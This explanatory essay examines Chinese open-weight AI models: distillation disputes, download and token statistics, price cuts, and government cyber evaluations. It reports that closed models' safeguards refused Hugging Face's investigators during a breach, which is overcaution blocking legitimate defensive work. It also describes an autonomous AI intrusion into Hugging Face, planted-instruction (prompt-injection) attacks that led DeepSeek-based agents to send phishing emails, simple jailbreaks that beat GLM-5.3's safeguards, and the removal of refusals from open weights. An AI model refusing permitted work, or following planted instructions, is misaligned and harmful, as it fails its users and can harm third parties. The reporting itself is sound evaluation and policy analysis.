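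Distillation from an API saves money mainly in the later stages of development. It does little to reduce the cost of training a base model on a vast amount of text, and it doesn't change the cost of running the finished model. After training the base model, a lab has to teach it to reason, write software and use tools. One way is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. This requires building the tasks and a reliable way to score them. Thompson argues that Chinese labs can skip much of this work by training on the outputs of American models, and that the advantage has grown as this stage of training has become more important.

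In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Chan, nearly all the major American labs have published similar reports and want the US government to act. The labs are best placed to see the traffic, but they compete with the companies they accuse, and readers have to take their word for who was behind the accounts. Chan notes that large-scale distillation is hard to distinguish from legitimate use.

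Most of those who reply concede that distillation happens but dispute how much it matters or whether it is wrong. Chan thinks distillation alone can't explain how close K3 came to the best American models, and credits Chinese talent and investment. Thompson also says copying doesn't explain everything. He asks who has been wronged, since the American labs trained their own models on everyone else's writing, and proposes that the United States stop American AI companies from forbidding distillation in their terms of service. One of his reasons is that American developers who obey those terms can't learn directly from the best American models, so some learn from Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, for example, relied on Chinese models to start reinforcement learning for its own open model.

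If the American labs are right, distillation makes a Chinese open model cheaper to develop and so cheaper to give away. That helps explain how a company like Moonshot can afford to release its models, though we can infer little from it about whether anyone in Beijing wanted it to. Relying on distillation would also be a problem for the theory that China is out to ruin the American labs, because a company that learns from Claude or GPT needs somebody to keep paying for better versions of them.

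## Measured effects on use, prices and security

Chinese open models can weaken American companies' pricing power only if customers use them, and many clearly do. It is harder to tell how much of this use replaces American sales.

### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Qwen accounted for most of the Chinese total. In December 2025 alone, it had 87.5 million downloads, more than the 61.3 million for Meta's Llama, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. The comparison excludes Google, whose small Gemma models are also popular.

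Developers also build on Qwen more than on any other model family. A derivative is an existing model that someone has trained further, for example to handle legal documents. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Making a derivative takes more work than downloading a model, so it is better evidence of interest.

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files. If a software team's automatic tests fetch a small Qwen model 100 times a day, they add 3,000 downloads a month without serving any customers. A bank that fetches a DeepSeek model once, stores it and uses it to serve a million people adds one download. Neither the team nor the bank pays the model's developer. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but find that their other usage data show the same trend.

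Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, also account for about three-quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models drew as many downloads as all the open models of Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI together. Models of that size don't compete with Claude or GPT for difficult work, and the large Chinese models that do, such as Kimi and GLM, make up a small part of the total.

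China's lead is much narrower when each user is counted as making at most one download per day, as Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) did in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American developers 15.8 per cent, and DeepSeek was ahead of Qwen. The researchers also included image models and credited repackaged models to whoever uploaded the copy, which probably explains part of the difference between the counts.

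### Use in science

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific papers for the names of language models and used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Papers that used a single family of models are the most informative, because their authors had to choose. GPT's share of these papers fell from 81 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in 2026, while Qwen's reached 22 per cent. The share using Meta's Llama fell over the last year, and Kimi appeared in only 0.1 per cent.

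Much of the growth came from China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of the 2026 papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. The share among papers with no visible link was 0.3 per cent in 2023, so Chinese models have spread abroad too. The split between China and elsewhere is uncertain because country data were missing for most of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Scientists are also unusual customers, since many have small budgets and some need to inspect or preserve the model.

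### Tokens and money

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models, records how many tokens each one processes. According to Lambert and Brand, the Chinese share of tokens processed by each month's ten most-used open models rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. These figures exclude closed models.

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 64 per cent of OpenRouter traffic when R1 came out in January 2025 and 62 per cent a year later. By late July 2026 their share had fallen to 23 per cent. Their traffic still grew almost fortyfold over those 18 months, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, because the whole market grew more than a hundredfold.

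Longpre and colleagues distrust OpenRouter as a measure of AI model use because its users are a limited group and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. A company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic does not appear in OpenRouter's figures.

Token shares are also a poor guide to revenue. A study that Taboga cites found that between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open ones. Closed models would therefore have received about 97 per cent of spending. At those prices, the four American labs' 23 per cent share of tokens in July 2026 would have brought them about 70 per cent of spending. This estimate is rough because prices have since changed. But Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reports the same pattern in August 2026.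 Eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, but Chinese models led in spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories.

### Why free weights don't make AI free

Thompson's three suppliers can each make ten units, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and together they sell 25 at $20 each. Suppose the units are correct answers and a fourth company downloads an open model. It has spent nothing on research but still needs chips and electricity for every answer, and it can produce ten answers at a cost of $12 each. If buyers still want 25, they no longer need the most expensive supplier, and the price falls to $15.

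| Cost per answer | Profit before | Profit after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | $100 | $50 |
| $12 (new company) | – | $30 |
| $15 | $50 | $0 |
| $20 | $0 | Out of the market |

The lowest-cost supplier still makes money, but only half as much, and it may have to fund its next model from that $50. The new company doesn't have that expense. An open release can therefore threaten a lab's research budget well before it makes the lab's models unprofitable to run.

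In Stratechery, Thompson argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the lowest-cost suppliers, because they serve models on a huge scale and their models need fewer tokens to reach an answer. He highly doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to run, and thinks they only look cheap because a shortage of computing power lets the American labs charge far more than their costs. The labs don't publish those costs, so his argument is an informed guess.

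List prices can overstate how much a model saves its users. In July 2026 Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, half of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on a standard set of tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, twice the median for other models. The full set cost $2,437 to run on K3 and $3,443 on Sol, a saving of 29 per cent, and K3 was less than half as fast. The cheapest model in Taboga's comparison was xAI's Grok 4.5, a closed American model. It completed the set for $640, slightly less than GLM-5.2 at $712, though both scored somewhat below K3.

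Chinese models do better in other comparisons. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

### The price cuts of summer 2026

Liu reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 cost $10 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2. A Los Angeles entrepreneur told Liu that GLM-5.2, running on his own server, was as good as Claude for about 70 per cent of his daily work. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

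All three models rank below their makers' flagships, and one would expect open competition to affect the prices of such lower-tier models first. The timing fits the weak version of the claim. But Grok 4.5 was also pushing prices down, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast, efficient model, within days of K3. Chinese competition probably contributed to the price cuts, but nobody has separated the effect of publishing weights from the effect of selling a good model cheaply.

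There was little sign of commoditisation at the top of the market. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 in July, more than three times K3's price, and still had more demand than it could easily serve. American companies seem to be losing pricing power over routine work while keeping it for the hardest tasks. Some customers also pay for a contract, technical support and someone to hold liable, which don't come with a downloaded model.

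### Two falls in the stock market

Share prices give a rough idea of whom investors expected Chinese models to hurt. Taboga compared price changes around the two best-known releases.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | n/a | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | n/a | −1.8% |
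| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | n/a | −35.1% |

DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, and investors concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. They were wrong, at least over the following year, when Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion. Moonshot's K3 release came with no such news about costs. The companies that lost most were Chinese labs selling much the same thing as Moonshot, while Alibaba and Tencent, which have many other businesses, hardly moved. The release did more immediate damage to Chinese labs than to American ones, even if someone in Beijing had designed it to hurt the American labs.

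These figures are weak evidence. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 chip shares were also falling generally and investors were reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few trades may move the price.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that catches criminals using its closed model can shut their accounts, tighten its filters or withdraw the model. Once it publishes a model's weights, it has no control over the copies, and users can remove the model's trained refusals, often easily. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the resulting risk of misuse irreversible. The risk applies equally to American open models.

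The lag between closed and open models matters for security as well as for business. If a closed model can break into software in February and an open one can do it in June, defenders have four months to fix what they can. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released during most of 2025.

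On a broader range of skills, CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two that DeepSeek could not have seen. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one set of competition mathematics, but on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other languages V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. To combine the results, CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as examiners do with students and questions. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and V4 Pro 800, which means that GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time.

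### The test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together just before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from two exercises. In one, ExploitBench, the model receives one of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, and has to turn it into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Neither managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

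The other exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it a way in.

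The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards for this comparison to measure the models' maximum capabilities. A criminal with an ordinary account would get less help from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any task in the tests, so the practical gap for an attacker is probably smaller than the gap in scores.

### Did GLM catch up with Mythos?

*New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) describes a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability, so an equally capable model that anyone could download would have been alarming.

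Government tests two weeks later did not show a near match. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and ExploitBench gives the model the flaw. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which AI systems had to find one common type of flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent, ahead of two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code at 37 and 28 per cent. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored at least 53 per cent, which suggests that the tools around a model can matter more than the model.

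Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August and said the model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic then tested the model and found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, but none of them worked on Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous, but its finding that GLM-5.3 is highly capable does little to make its own product look better. GLM-5.3 came about four months after Mythos Preview, a gap at the short end of the range that AISI had measured.

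### Risks tied to Chinese origin

Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with state intelligence, so a business that uses DeepSeek's own app or API has reason to worry about its data. Australia banned DeepSeek products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech state administration adopted a similar restriction that July. Taboga points out that rules banning a provider can fail to distinguish between a remote service and a local copy of the weights, which sends no data to DeepSeek.

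Political bias is harder to avoid, because a developer can train it into the weights. In September 2025 CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The models tested are now old, and the announcement was not neutral in tone; it came with a statement from the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates". The bias may not matter much to a company that uses a model to write code, but it matters more to one that uses it to answer students' questions about history.

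The same evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them, for example by sending phishing emails. This weakness is not inherent to Chinese models. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 the following summer, none of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind succeeded, although an automated system that kept inventing new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against closed American models.

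### The breach at Hugging Face

Defenders can use open models too, and sometimes they have little choice. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's servers. The Decoder reported that the attackers were OpenAI models. Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading American models to investigate, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries, according to an account quoted by Stratechery.

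Hugging Face afterwards advised other companies to set up a capable model that they can run themselves before an attack happens. This avoids refusals and keeps stolen passwords and other evidence inside the company. Thompson concludes that Washington should loosen the restrictions on American models for security work and help American developers of open models compete. An American open model of equal ability would have served Hugging Face just as well, but GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model available when Z.ai released it that June.
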